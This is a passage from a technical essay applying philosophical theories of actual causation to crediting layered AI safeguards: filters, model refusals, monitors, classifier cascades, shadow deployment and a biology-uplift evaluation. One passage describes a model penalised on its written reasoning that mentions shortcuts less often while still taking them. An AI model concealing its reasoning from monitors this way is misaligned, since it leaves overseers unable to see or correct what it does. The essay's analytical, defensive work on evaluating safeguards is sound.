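The table leaves out a case where productive actual causation gives an answer most people reject. If a bodyguard adds an antidote to coffee that nobody poisoned, the antidote counts as a cause of survival under this definition. The antidote doesn't affect whether the coffee is poisoned, so the poison can be a witness, which means we may suppose the coffee was poisoned. Lee and Bareinboim acknowledge this and think a separate theory of normality should handle it.

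Adding a variable for what the safeguard did solves this problem too. In the running example, T = 0 if the clerk's request is harmless. The filter's readiness can affect H only through F, and with A set to 0, F stays at 0 whatever else we suppose. The path therefore fails condition 2, and the idle filter gets no credit.

### The filter with early exit

We can now test whether the filter's block, F = 1, caused the safe outcome in the running example. Setting F to 0 changes R from 0 to 1, because the model then refuses, so R cannot be a witness. T, A and B keep their values, so they can all be witnesses.

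We set B to 0, supposing that the model was not ready. If F is also 0, then R = (1 and 0 and not 0) = 0 and H = (1 and not 0 and not 0) = 1. Neither change is enough alone, since the model refuses if only F is 0 and the filter blocks if only B is 0, so condition 1 holds. Condition 2 holds because F appears in the equation for H. For condition 3, if the filter had not blocked the request, F = 0 could meet condition 1 only if changing F to 1 could lead to harm. It can't, because H is 0 whenever F is 1, so condition 3 holds and the block is a cause.

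This witness is also more plausible than the modified test's witness, in which the model is ready but fails to refuse, because here we imagine only that the model was not ready.

The model's readiness, B = 1, is not a cause. B can affect H only through R, which was actually 0. Setting B to 0 leaves R at 0, so condition 2 fails.

If we assume that the AI model always refuses a harmful request that reaches it, we can leave B out of the causal model, and the equation for R becomes R = T and not F. Setting F to 0 still changes R, so only T and A can be witnesses. H = 0 whatever the value of T, because the AI model refuses when T is 1 and there is no threat when T is 0. Condition 1 therefore fails, and the filter's block is not a cause.

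We could instead keep B and leave out R. Substituting the equation for R into the one for H gives H = T and not F and not B. The filter and the model's readiness now play identical roles, and each is a cause, with the other as witness.

| Variables for the backup | Is the filter's block a cause? | Is the model's readiness a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| B and R (readiness and refusal) | Yes | No |
| R only | No | Not in the model |
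| B only | Yes | Yes |

In all three versions, the model refuses if the filter fails to block this request. The versions differ only in what they allow to vary. Lee and Bareinboim prove that, under certain conditions, a verdict of "not a cause" still holds when new variables are added, but they leave open whether all verdicts do. The filter example shows that not all verdicts do. If the model's readiness is exogenous, it can't be a witness, and the block is not a cause. Adding B as an endogenous copy of that readiness makes the block a cause, even though the relations among the other variables stay the same.

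Whether Lee and Bareinboim's definition credits the filter also depends on which variables are endogenous. They say that early preemption has the structure of a switch. If Billy holds back because he sees Suzy throw, her throw determines which of them breaks the bottle, and under their definition it is not a cause of the breakage. A pipeline with early exit works the same way, because the filter's block is the reason the model doesn't act. In their equation, though, Billy's willingness to throw is exogenous. If we make it endogenous, we can suppose that Billy was unwilling, and Suzy's throw becomes a cause.

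In a pipeline with early exit, a filter team can claim credit under this test only if it treats the model's readiness as something that could have been different. That is reasonable if the model sometimes complies with similar requests, but harder to justify if the backup is a fixed rule that rejects every message of a certain type. If the filter and the model instead run in parallel, R doesn't depend on F, so R can be a witness. With R set to 0, the filter's block is a cause whether or not the causal model includes B.

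Lee and Bareinboim suggest two other ways to restore Suzy's credit. One is to include who broke the bottle in the description of the outcome. The other comes from the legal doctrine of *novus actus interveniens*, under which a person's voluntary act breaks a causal chain. We label Billy's decision as voluntary, cut the arrows leading into it, and hold it at its actual value. If we treated the AI model's refusal the same way, we would hold R at 0, and the filter would get credit, as it does under the modified test. But the modeler has to decide which acts are voluntary, and it is not obvious that a refusal instilled by training should count.

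### When the backup is doing its job

Another way to separate early preemption from switches is to ask whether the backup was deviant, meaning that it departed from what is normal or right. Beckers (2026) traces how Andreas and Günther came to rely on this test. Across seven papers they proposed seven definitions of causation. At first they distinguished the two cases by structure alone, and later by whether the backup was deviant.

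Beckers tests this with two stories. In the first, which comes from Hitchcock, a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by to shoot if the trainee loses their nerve. The trainee's shot caused the death. In the second, the victim reaches a hospital alive, and a trainee surgeon removes the bullet while a supervisor stands by to operate if the trainee cannot. This story has the same structure, and it seems just as clear that the trainee surgeon saved the patient. But a supervising surgeon ought to be ready to operate, so the backup is not deviant, and under the later definitions the trainee did not cause the patient's survival.

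Safeguards are much more like the surgeons than the assassins. A model that would refuse if the filter failed is doing what its developers want, so the later definitions would deny the filter credit. A rule that gives credit only when the backup was doing something wrong is little use for systems where every backup is supposed to be there.

### Staged rescues again

In the story of the two bodyguards, the equations were poison = antidote and survival = max(1 − poison, antidote). Removing the antidote changes the poison from 1 to 0, so under Lee and Bareinboim's rule the poison cannot be a witness, and there are no other variables to choose from. Survival is then max(1 − 0, 0) = 1, so condition 1 fails and the assistant gets no credit. The rule also gives the usual answer for Hall's short circuit.

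The test also works for the monitor that orders a harmful draft and then deletes it. Switching off the monitor changes both the draft and the deletion, so neither can be a witness, and the monitor is not a cause of the safe outcome. The deletion, taken by itself, is a cause, as it was under the but-for test.

These results have a drawback. The poisoning with a backup assassin has the same equations as the staged rescue, so the assassin who poisons the coffee does not count as a cause of the death either. As with the filter, we can change this by adding a variable for the backup assassin's willingness.

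But the same move is available to the assistant bodyguard. Let N be 1 if Buddy is too kind to poison coffee that contains no antidote. In the story N is 1, and the equation for the poison becomes:

poison = max(antidote, 1 − N)

N doesn't depend on the antidote, so it can be a witness. If we remove the antidote and set N to 0, the poison is max(0, 1) = 1 and survival is max(0, 0) = 0. Neither change alone is fatal. The antidote affects survival directly, and a coffee with the antidote is always safe, so conditions 2 and 3 also hold and the assistant now counts as a cause of the rescue.

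N plays the same role here that B plays for the filter. The definition gives the verdicts most people want if we include the model's readiness and leave out Buddy's kindness, but nothing in the definition justifies treating them differently. The relevant difference may well be that models sometimes fail to refuse, while nothing in the story suggests that Buddy would ever really poison anyone. But that is a judgment about what is likely or normal, which the definition was meant to avoid.

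The doctrine of voluntary acts makes this problem worse. Buddy's poisoning is fully voluntary, so we would cut its link to the antidote and hold the poison variable at 1, meaning present. The victim would then die without the antidote, so the staged rescue would count as a real one.

### The cost of running the test

Lee and Bareinboim give an algorithm that checks whether one candidate caused the outcome. It goes through the paths from the candidate to the outcome and the possible witnesses for each path, storing intermediate results to avoid repeating work. It also saves time by limiting witnesses to variables that can influence something on the path.

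The running time is at most on the order of n² · d^O(k^L), where n is the number of variables, d is the largest number of values any variable can take, k is the largest number of variables that feed directly into any one variable, and L is the number of arrows in the longest path. The time grows with the square of n if k and L are fixed, but it can grow extremely fast if they aren't.

The authors tested the algorithm on random models with up to 20 two-valued variables, using 50 models for each setting and stopping any run after 10 seconds. When at most three variables fed into any other, the median time at 20 variables was under a second. Their implementations of the modified Halpern-Pearl test, the Beckers and Vennekens definition and counterfactual NESS all exceeded the 10-second limit beyond about 12 variables. The algorithm's speed advantage shrank as the authors allowed more variables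 to feed into each one.

Layered safeguards can make the theoretical limit too large to be useful in practice. With seven safeguards and early exit, the equation for harm contains the threat and seven possible blocks, so k = 8. The longest path runs from the threat through every safeguard to the harm, so L is also 8, and k^L is more than 16 million.

The problem becomes easier if we add a variable for whether the request reaches each stage. A safeguard then blocks the request if the safeguard is ready and the request reaches it, and a request that reaches a stage and is not blocked there reaches the next one. Each variable now depends directly on at most two others. The model has 22 variables, counting the threat as the request reaching the first stage and the harm as the request getting past the last one. That is slightly more than Lee and Bareinboim tested. The longest path has 14 arrows,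 compared with 5 to 10 in their random models with at most three inputs per variable.

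## Choosing the variables

Suppose an engineer simplifies the causal model of the running example by leaving out R, the variable for whether the AI model refuses. Substituting the equation for R into the one for H leaves two equations:

- F = T and A
- H = T and not F and not B

The equations without R give the same value of H as the original equations for every combination of T, A, B and F. In the actual case, T, A, B and F are all 1 and H is 0, as before. With the original equations, the filter's block was a cause of the safe outcome by itself under the modified Halpern-Pearl test, because we could hold R at its actual value of 0. Without R, setting F to 0 leaves H at 0 because B is still 1, and setting B to 0 leaves H at 0 because F is still 1. Only setting both to 0 gives H = 1, so the block and the AI model's readiness are now a joint cause, even though the AI model never saw the request.

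The deployment has not changed, but preemption has turned into overdetermination because the shorter causal model represents two different designs in the same way. If the filter and the AI model ran in parallel, R would equal (T and B), and leaving R out would give the same equation for H.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, describe the same effect with Suzy and Billy. If the only variables are the two throws and the shattering, both throws count as causes, and the causal model cannot distinguish Suzy's rock hitting first from both rocks hitting together. They suggest that adding variables matters when it creates a new path of arrows. If lightning and an arsonist's match both start a forest fire, adding a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire still leaves only two paths. In the rock example, adding variables for whose rock hits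 creates a third path, from Suzy's throw through her hit and Billy's miss to the bottle. R likewise adds a path from the filter's block to the outcome, because the block keeps the AI model from refusing.

Gallow objects more strongly to models like the shorter one. In a case with the same structure, Gallow calls the reduced model incorrect because it implies that the cause and its backup affect the outcome along separate paths, when in fact one interferes with the other.

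### Criteria for variables and their values

Halpern and Hitchcock accept that there is no single correct set of variables. But a poor choice leads to equations that are wrong or misleading about interventions, so reviewers have specific grounds for objecting to it.

A variable's values should exclude each other and cover every option. McDonald's *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* calls these requirements exclusivity and exhaustivity. A log field named "stopped by", whose only values are "filter" and "model", meets neither requirement, because in a parallel design both may stop the same request, and sometimes neither does. Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate the problem with a variable that is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle and 0 if Billy's does. The bottle shatters on either value, so the shattering never depends on Suzy's throw, whatever else we suppose. Similarly,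 a causal model built on "stopped by" cannot represent a request that gets through, so no safeguard can count as a cause of the safe outcome.

How many values a variable needs depends on what else is in the model. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a homeowner whose front door is stuck and opens only with a solid push. The variable for the push needs only two values, one for a solid push and one for anything less. If any push also sets off a burglar alarm, the variable needs three values, because a normal push sets off the alarm without opening the door. Likewise, the variable for a filter that alerts an operator at a moderate risk score and blocks at a high one needs three values.

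Leaving out some of a variable's possible values can also hide which of two rules prevailed. In another of their examples, a sergeant and a major both order soldiers to march, and the soldiers would obey the major if the orders conflicted. If marching is the only order the variables allow, the model cannot represent a conflict. Suppose a company-wide rule and a team's own rule both block a request, and the company's rule wins any conflict. If each rule can only take the values "block" and "no rule", the block looks overdetermined. Adding a third value, "allow", shows the difference between the rules, because setting the company's rule to "allow" lets the request through, while no change to the team's rule has any effect. Under the modified test, only the company's rule caused the block.

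Different variables should represent distinct things. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that Martha cannot say "hello" loudly without saying "hello" as a matter of logic, not causation. A dashboard breaks this rule if it has one variable for "the safeguards worked" and another for "the filter blocked", because the filter is one of the safeguards. No intervention can make the filter block a request while the safeguards as a whole do nothing, so an arrow between the two variables would show a relation that is true by definition as if it were causal.

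Two variables can also be linked because one has a value only when the other takes a particular value. Suppose a variable records whether the AI model's answer was harmless or harmful. If the filter blocks the request, there is no answer, so the variable needs a third value for "no answer". Halpern and Hitchcock use this kind of link to explain why a coroner does not list birth among the causes of death. If a variable records whether Jones died shortly before turning 80 or lived on, Jones must have been born for either value to apply, so the causal model cannot represent what would have happened if Jones had not been born.

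Events at different times need different variables. Suppose an attacker's morning request fails, and the attacker will try again at noon, and succeed, unless the code has already arrived. Let V be 1 if the attacker tries again and D be 1 if the code arrives at any time. Then V = not D and D = V, which has no solution. If D instead has three values, for no delivery, a morning delivery and a noon delivery, the equations are still circular, and they imply that forcing a delivery at noon would affect the attacker's earlier decision to try again. Using separate variables, D₁ for a morning delivery and D₂ for a noon delivery, gives V = not D₁ and D₂ = V, which are not circular. Halpern and Hitchcock work through the same three options for a careless camper who will start a forest fire in June unless a fire in May cancels the trip.

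This problem doesn't arise in Hall's neuron networks, because each neuron can fire only at its designated time and the usual model gives each neuron one variable. The equivalent for a pipeline is one variable for each physical part at each time it can act. A filter that checks every message in a five-message conversation needs five variables, one for whether it blocks each message.

When either of two safeguards could have caused the safe outcome, the model needs a variable like R, whose value depends on which one did. Halpern and Hitchcock compare such a variable to evidence in a murder trial. If a bullet entered from the left, and the other suspect's bullet would have entered from the right, the prosecution needs the side of entry as a variable. The time of death could also serve, if the other shot would have killed the victim a few seconds later.

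### Equations with definite answers

Setting a variable to a value should have a definite result. In *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2016), James Woodward defends criteria for choosing variables according to how well they meet this requirement. Total cholesterol is a standard example of a variable that fails it, because raising it may or may not harm the heart, depending on which kind of cholesterol goes up.

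F = 0 can be ambiguous in the same way. It means that the filter didn't block the request, either because it classified the request as harmless or because it crashed. Suppose the gateway, which passes requests from one stage to the next, rejects everything while the filter is down. Then a request that the filter misclassifies as harmless reaches the AI model, but a request that arrives during a crash does not. The equation for R is therefore ambiguous until we give F separate values for "passed" and "crashed".

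Investigators must also be able to change one equation while leaving the others in force, a property known as modularity. Gallow's *A Theory of Structural Determination* illustrates this with a scale whose reading depends on how hard someone presses on it. We could keep a person off the scale by putting a dead five-pound rat there. That changes the force the person exerts, but it also adds five pounds to whatever reading that force would produce, so it is not an intervention on the force in the technical sense.

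A developer can make this mistake with a single "safe mode" setting that turns on the filter and adds refusal instructions to the AI model's prompt. Turning the setting off changes both F and the AI model's readiness. If harm follows, the developer learns that the outcome depended on the setting, but not which safeguard mattered. To assess the filter's effect with the equations, the developer needs a way to turn off the filter alone.

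### Possibilities worth taking seriously

A causal model can allow too many possibilities as well as too few. Halpern and Hitchcock return to the example of an engineer who switches a train onto the left-hand track, when the right-hand track would have led to the same station. They advise against using a separate variable for the train's presence on each track, because the train cannot be on both. To represent the danger that a track fails, the modeler should give each track a variable for whether it is blocked. Under the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition, throwing the switch can then be a cause of the train's arrival, because we may suppose that the other track was blocked.

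Whether that is a good result depends on how likely a blockage was. Take the router that sends a harmful request to one of two AI models when both would refuse it. If the model that didn't receive the request is a new release that often complies with similar ones, its failure is a serious possibility, and the router may deserve some credit for avoiding it. If the two are copies of one model on different servers, there is little reason to include a variable for that failure.

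Deciding which possibilities are serious is close to deciding which states are normal, and philosophers disagree about whether a theory of causation needs both kinds of judgment. Blanchard and Schaffer argue in *Cause Without Default* (2017) that it does not need defaults, which are judgments about which states are normal. They argue that the cases that seem to require defaults are badly modeled, and that a better choice of variables gives the right verdicts. They regard people's sensitivity to norms as a bias in causal judgment, not part of causation itself. McDonald also looks for a solution in the choice of model. *Essential Structure for Causal Models* defends a new principle for when a model is fit for analyzing causation.

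Halpern and Hitchcock, who do use defaults, concede that defaults give the modeler a lot of freedom. A modeler can make any causal claim false in the model by ranking the actual situation as more normal than every situation that could serve as a witness. Halpern and Hitchcock look to psychology and law for limits on that freedom. What counts as normal may depend on how often something happens, on moral rules, on an institution's policies or on how a part is supposed to function. For example, if a seat belt that meets the legal standard breaks under extreme force, then under the law the circumstances of the accident are to blame, not the belt.

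A written specification could serve the same purpose for a filter. If the specification allows the filter to miss one request in 100 of a certain kind, reviewers can treat such a miss as a serious possibility without arguing about it afterward.

### How finely to describe the outcome

The outcome is a variable too, and the way we describe it can decide who caused it. Lee and Bareinboim show this with a file server. Alice and Bob each send a file to the same location, Alice first. If only one of them had sent a file, the server would have kept that one. When both do, the result depends on the server's policy:

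| Policy | What the server keeps | Who caused the server to hold exactly this? | Who caused it to hold any file at all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | Alice's file | Alice | Both |
| Overwrite | Bob's file | Bob | Both |
| Merge | Both files | Both | Both |

Under the lock policy, the server's exact contents depend on Alice, because the server would have held Bob's file if she had sent nothing. They do not depend on Bob, because Alice's file would have been there anyway. Under the overwrite policy, the contents depend on Bob and not on Alice. This rarely happens with physical objects, since Billy's rock would have to put the bottle back together and break it again. If we ask only whether the server holds any file, all three policies become cases of ordinary overdetermination, and under the modified test Alice and Bob are two parts of a joint cause. The main definitions that Lee and Bareinboim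 compare give the same causes in every case, so the description of the outcome matters more here than the choice of definition.

The filter team could use this to its advantage. The user gets an error notice when the filter blocks a request and a polite explanation when the AI model refuses it. Suppose we replace H with a variable whose values are "code", "error notice" and "explanation". Setting F to 0 then changes the outcome from "error notice" to "explanation", so the block passes even the but-for test without needing a witness, although the model is a reliable backup.

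Distinguishing between kinds of safe outcome makes credit too easy to get. The router's choice would be a cause of "the first AI model refused", although the second would have refused as well. The monitor that orders a harmful draft and then deletes it would be a cause of the error notice, since without the monitor the user would have received an explanation. Neither made anyone safer. In this version, the block caused a particular kind of safe outcome, but the review was meant to find out why there was no harm.

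With still more detail, almost everything becomes a cause. If the outcome includes the millisecond at which the notice appeared, the load on the server and the length of the message are but-for causes of it. Philosophers call an outcome described this finely *fragile*. Lee and Bareinboim reply that this confuses the detail in the model with the detail in the question. "Why did the bottle shatter?" normally means "why did it shatter instead of staying whole?", and we can use that contrast to decide which differences to ignore. This is a good reply as long as someone fixes the contrast before the teams start choosing descriptions. In the hospital case, the contrast is between delivering the attack code and not delivering it.

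A variable can also have too few values. Suppose an output filter cuts off an answer after the user has already received half of the attack code. If the harm variable H can only be 0 or 1, the investigator has to count this as either a safe outcome or a complete failure. If H can be "none", "part" or "all", the investigator can identify the filter as a cause of the user getting only part of the code, without implying that it prevented all harm.

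The same question arises for the cause. Lee and Bareinboim cite the philosopher Stephen Yablo's view that a cause should be proportional to its effect. Striking a match causes a fire, and the exact angle of the strike doesn't matter. If a filter blocks every request with a risk score above 0.9 and a request scores 0.973, the useful cause of the block is that the score was above 0.9.

### When the recorded outcome is not the real one

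Even a well-described outcome doesn't help if the record measures something else. Suppose a developer means to penalize an AI model in training for taking shortcuts, but mistakenly applies the penalty to the model's written reasoning. The model may then mention its shortcuts less often without taking fewer of them.

A small causal model of one such case shows the difference. Let P be 1 if the penalty applies, K be 1 if the AI model takes a shortcut, and S be 1 if its reasoning mentions the shortcut. Suppose that on this occasion the penalty affects only what the AI model writes, so S is 1 exactly when K is 1 and P is 0. If K and P are both 1, S is 0. Setting P to 0 changes S to 1 and leaves K at 1. The penalty is therefore a but-for cause of the reasoning not mentioning the shortcut, but it has no effect on whether the AI model takes the shortcut. An investigator who used S as the outcome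 would wrongly conclude that the penalty prevented the shortcut.

Deployed pipelines face the same risk when a safeguard is also used to measure harm. If "no harm" means that the output filter found no attack code in the answer, any attack code the filter misses counts as a safe outcome. This measure also fails the distinctness requirement, because the model includes the filter's verdict both as a possible cause and as part of the effect. It should be possible to check H without relying on any of the safeguards under review.

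### Are the verdicts relative to a model?

These criteria rule out many causal models, but they usually leave more than one, and two acceptable models can imply different causes for the same outcome. Halpern and Pearl accept this and define causation relative to a model. This doesn't make the equations any less objective. Halpern and Hitchcock add that different choices of variables may reflect different interests. After a serious traffic accident, a traffic engineer might blame the design of the road, an educator the driver's training, a sociologist the pub near the highway and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup. These answers are all reasonable, but they require different variables.

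Lee and Bareinboim defend making causation relative to a model, though they quote Hall's objection that this is "plainly silly". They argue that if a dispute about causes comes down to a dispute about models, people can at least see what they disagree about. In their view, other theories contain similar choices, hidden in rules about witnesses or normality.

To get a single answer from all the correct causal models, Gallow notes, we could say that C caused E if at least one of them gives that result, or only if all of them do. McDonald reports that most theories take the first, permissive option, while Hall takes the second, strict one. If we count parts of causes as causes in the two causal models of the hospital request, with and without R, the permissive rule credits both the filter and the AI model's readiness. The strict rule credits only the filter, because the AI model's readiness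 has no causal role in the model that includes R. The permissive rule favors anyone seeking credit for a safeguard, because it makes it easy to show that the safeguard was a cause and hard to show that it wasn't.

### Adding variables

Halpern and Hitchcock suggest adding variables to see whether the verdict settles. If it keeps switching, an opposing lawyer can fairly object to any model in the series. If it stops changing, that is a strong reason to accept the model at which it settled. But Halpern's proof about adding variables showed that the verdict may never stop changing. The proof concerns *conservative extensions*, which add variables but preserve the result of every intervention on the old ones. Putting R back into the shorter model is a conservative extension, and it removes the AI model's share of the credit.

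A team could try to win that share back with another variable. Suppose it adds a health check, Y, that reports whether the AI model is ready, so that Y = B. It then writes the equation for harm so that a block works only if the health check is accurate:

H = T and not R and not (F and Y = B)

As long as nobody tampers with Y, it equals B, and the new equation gives the same results as the old one. But we can now hold Y at 1 and set B to 0. The report is then false, the block has no effect, and H is 1. The AI model's readiness has become a cause of the safe outcome.

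The trick fails because the equation is false. In an ordinary deployment, a false health report does not disable the filter's block, and an engineer could confirm this by faking one on a test server. Adding a variable means making claims about what would happen if someone changed it, and those claims have to be true. A verdict that depends on an added variable therefore needs good evidence for that variable's equation. The evidence for R is clearly good enough, because the AI model does not process blocked requests in this pipeline.

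### Removing variables

Gallow approaches the problem from the other direction and wants verdicts that stay the same when we remove inessential variables. We would then not need to worry that a verdict might change because we had noticed one more detail. The modified test does not meet this standard, as a pipeline with two filters shows. When the first filter flags a request (F = 1), it tells the gateway to drop the request and tells the second filter to skip it. Let G be 1 if the gateway drops the request on the first filter's instruction. In this example only, let B and R stand for the second filter's readiness and its block:

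- G = F
- R = T and B and not F
- H = T and not G and not R

In the actual case, T, B, F and G are 1, and R and H are 0. If we hold R at 0 and change F to 0, G becomes 0 and H becomes 1, so the first filter's flag (F) caused the safe outcome (H = 0).

Now we simplify. Gallow allows us to take background conditions for granted and replace them with their actual values, provided that each remaining equation can still produce every value of its variable. With T and B fixed at 1, R = not F and H = not G and not R. R now has a single input, F, which does not feed directly into H, and R affects nothing except H. On Gallow's criteria it is inessential, so we can remove it as well:

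H = F and not G

This equation is correct under the conditions we have fixed. Harm occurs if the first filter flags the request, which makes the second filter skip it, and the gateway then fails to drop it. But setting F to 0 now gives H = 0 whether or not we hold G at 1, so the first filter's flag is no longer a cause.

Gallow concludes that a theory must handle preemption without relying on a variable for the backup's action. Gallow's own theory, which requires a cause to transmit deviance, was designed to do this. But the example also gives a reason to doubt that B was inessential, because fixing B at 1 assumes that the second filter was ready, which is often exactly what the teams disagree about. An investigator who wants to know how the verdict depends on the backup should keep both B and R in the model, even if that means giving up invariance.

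### Accuracy and background possibilities

Requiring an accurate model may not settle such disputes. Blanchard and Schaffer, quoted in McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, observe that a model represents a concrete situation, so we can ask whether it does so faithfully. But McDonald argues in the paper on relativity that a model is accurate only relative to a set of background possibilities, called a *modal profile*.

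The argument starts with two lamps controlled by one switch. The first lamp is on when the switch is up, and the second is on when it is down. There is only one copper wire, so current can flow through only one lamp at a time. If we hold the wiring fixed, the first lamp being on and the second lamp being on are mutually exclusive states. They are therefore not distinct and must be values of a single variable. But someone could easily add a second wire, and then both lamps could be on together. If we allow for that, the lamps need separate variables. Whether a set of variables is permissible therefore depends on what we hold fixed, even when the lamps and the switch are the same.

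The running example works the same way. With early exit, the filter's block and the AI model's refusal can't both happen. If we hold the order of processing fixed, we might replace F and R with one variable, Z, whose values are "filter", "model" and "neither". Harm then occurs only if T = 1 and Z is "neither". Changing Z from "filter" to "neither" leads to harm, so the block is still a cause. But the filter's readiness is no longer a cause by itself. If we set A to 0, Z becomes "model" and there is no harm, and there is also no harm if we hold Z at "filter". Harm occurs only if we set both A and B to 0, so the two kinds of readiness are a cause only together, as they were after we dropped R.

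The early exit is a design choice that an engineer could reverse, probably in a few minutes, and both safeguards could then stop the same request. That is a good reason to treat the early exit as something that could have been different, and so to keep F and R separate. But this reason depends on a judgment about which possibilities matter, and the equations alone don't provide that judgment.

Equations are relative in this sense too. McDonald's example is Alice, a pigeon who pecks only at scarlet things and lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. "If the chip were red, Alice would peck" is true if we hold fixed what the factory makes, because the only red chips there are scarlet. It is false if the chip could have been any shade of red. So the chip's being red is a cause of Alice's pecking relative to what is possible in the factory yard, but not relative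 to everything physically possible.

Whether a causal claim about a filter is true often depends on what we hold fixed. Suppose a filter blocks any message containing the word "exploit", and every attacker so far has used that word. The claim "The filter blocked the message because the sender asked for attack code" is true if we hold fixed how attackers write, but false if an attacker could have asked for the same code in other words. The developer can rely on the claim only until an attacker asks without using the word "exploit".

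McDonald concludes that causation itself is relative to a modal profile, and that ordinary causal claims leave the profile unstated. On this view, once we have said what we are holding fixed, it is not up to us what caused what. McDonald also expects people to prefer causal claims that hold under ordinary conditions, because people can use them without keeping track of unusual background facts. Similarly, in Gallow's account of structural equations, an equation is correct if, within a certain range of possibilities, the values on its right-hand side determine the value on its left.

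Teams reviewing a safeguard should therefore record what they held fixed along with their verdict. For example, they might write, "The filter caused the safe outcome, given that attackers use this vocabulary." Others can check this claim, and they will know to stop relying on it if attackers change their vocabulary.

### A checklist for a pipeline

An investigator can apply the criteria in this order, before running any test of causation:

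1. Define the harm and the contrast. State what would count as harm, by when, and what it is compared with. Choose a way to check it that does not rely on the safeguards under review.
2. List the parts. Give each safeguard one variable for its readiness and another for its action, with separate variables for separate times. An action should mean that the safeguard stopped a real threat, so that false alarms earn no credit.
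3. Check the values. Make sure that each variable always has exactly one value, including when a component crashes, only raises an alert or never runs.
4. Check for overlap. Remove or redefine any variable that is part of another, follows from it by definition or makes sense only if another has a particular value.
5. Write the equations from the design of the system. For each one, name a change that an engineer could make to that part alone, and say what would follow.
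6. Look for the variable that separates the candidates. If every variable would have the same value whichever safeguard did the work, add one that would differ, or treat the safeguards as sharing the credit.
7. Write down what is held fixed, such as the order of processing and the kinds of attack considered, and why other possibilities were left out.
8. Add and remove a few variables and run the test again. If the verdict changes, report which variable changed it and what evidence supports that variable's equation.

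## What the records of a deployed system show

The running example gave the actual value of every variable. For a real request, an investigator has to recover those values from the system's records, which may contain very little. Suppose the log contains only one line, which shows that the input filter blocked a message at 10:42 and the gateway sent an error notice. From that line the investigator can infer that F = 1, but not the value of T, because filters also block harmless messages, or of B, because the AI model never saw this message.

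A review needs to tell at least these cases apart:

| Case | Was the request harmful? | What did the filter do? | Did the AI model run? | What did the AI model do, or what would it have done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with no working backup | Yes | Blocked | No | Would have complied |
| Filter with a ready backup | Yes | Blocked | No | Would have refused |
| Filter and AI model in parallel | Yes | Blocked | Yes | Refused |
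| False alarm | No | Blocked | No | Would have answered harmlessly |
| No threat | No | Passed | Yes | Answered harmlessly |

The log entry is the same whether the filter blocked something harmful with no working backup, blocked something harmful that a backup was ready to stop, or blocked something harmless in a false alarm. The safe outcome depended on the filter only in the first case.

To separate the cases, the system has to record four things about each request:

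1. *Whether a threat arrived.* This judgment should not come from the safeguards under review. People can supply it by reading a random sample of blocked and unblocked messages.
2. *Which safeguard acted first.* If several run at once, the useful entry is the signal that closed the session, which may not be the first verdict that any of them reached.
3. *Whether the later safeguards ran.* "Not run" needs its own value. An empty field could also mean that a safeguard crashed or that nobody saved its result.
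4. *What the later safeguards would have done.* This is the evidence for readiness, and most pipelines never produce it.

### Early exit and shadow mode

indepth.dev's *Building Model Armor*, an engineer's account of a filtering pipeline, describes two ways in which the fourth item goes missing. One is early exit after a block. The other is that the pipeline skips an expensive check whenever the cheap check in front of it allows the request. The log therefore lacks some verdicts on requests that got through as well as on those that didn't.

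Large developers deliberately send only some traffic to their stronger classifiers, to save money. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system for Anthropic's models in which a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the AI model's internal activations, decides which traffic goes to a second-stage classifier. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that surveys how the laboratories screen traffic, reports a similar cascade at Google DeepMind. The probe there passes about 8% of traffic to a stronger model, and the combination costs roughly a fiftieth as much as using the stronger model alone. There is no record of what the stronger model would have decided for the other 92%.

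Shadow deployment can show whether an AI model would have refused a request that a filter blocked first. The *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) defines shadow deployment as running a new model in parallel with the production system without affecting it, usually as the first step before a release. A developer can do the same with a safeguard that the blocked request never reached. After the filter blocks the request and the user gets the error notice, the gateway sends a copy of the request to the AI model in an isolated environment and records whether the model refuses.

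If the AI model complies in the shadow run, that is evidence that B was 0 and that the outcome depended on the filter. If it refuses, it was probably ready to refuse, and the outcome probably did not depend on the filter. One run is not conclusive, because the model can respond differently to the same prompt.

The shadow verdict belongs in a separate field. R was 0 on this occasion, and a refusal in an isolated environment an hour later doesn't change that. If an engineer records the shadow refusal as R = 1, preemption will look like overdetermination, and the filter's block will appear to be only part of a joint cause instead of a cause by itself.

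Running the AI model on blocked requests takes little extra compute if blocks are rare. The whole system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refuses 0.05% of production traffic, so running the model once for each refusal would add about one call per 2,000 requests. Running a compute-intensive classifier on everything that a lighter one lets through would cancel the compute savings, so the developer has to run it on a random sample of that traffic instead.

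A shadow run of an AI model that isn't ready will also produce attack code that would not otherwise have existed, and the developer has to delete it. Counting that deletion as a prevented attack would repeat the mistake of crediting the monitor for destroying a harmful draft that it had ordered.

### Refusals credited to the wrong safeguard

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) shows how easily early exit can mislead an evaluation. It studies assistants that answer biology questions, some of them dual-use, meaning that the answer could help either legitimate research or someone planning harm. The developer sends each question to an AI model hosted by another company, the provider. If the provider refuses, the refusal goes straight to the user. Otherwise, the developer's own safeguard, which Mahato calls a controller, reads the draft answer, scores it from 0 to 1, and chooses to allow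 it, add a warning, redact it or refuse. The system carries out that choice only if the score reaches a set threshold. If the score is lower, the user receives the draft unchanged.

Let P be 1 if the provider refuses and D be 1 if the controller intervenes, with D set to 0 whenever P is 1. Whether the system as a whole intervenes is then:

I = P + (1 − P)D

Mahato measured *selectivity*, the share of dual-use prompts on which the system intervenes minus the corresponding share for benign prompts on the same topics. By the equation for I, selectivity is exactly the sum of a part from the provider's refusals and a part that the controller adds.

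The main experiment paired each of two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with each of three controllers. Two controllers were moderators built on Claude and Gemini, and the third was a set of fixed rules about wording and format. Mahato fixed the plan in advance. A pair would pass if at least 95% of its results were complete, the upper confidence bound on its intervention rate in ordinary biology tasks was at most 20%, and the lower confidence bound on its selectivity was above zero. The experiment would succeed if two of the six pairs passed.

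Exactly two did, both with Opus 4.5. Judged by the system's final actions, the Gemini moderator and the fixed rules looked like two effective safeguards. Mahato then separated out the provider's refusals:

| Controller used with Opus 4.5 | Selectivity of the whole system | From the provider alone | Added by the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini moderator | +51.1 points | +55.3 | −4.3 |
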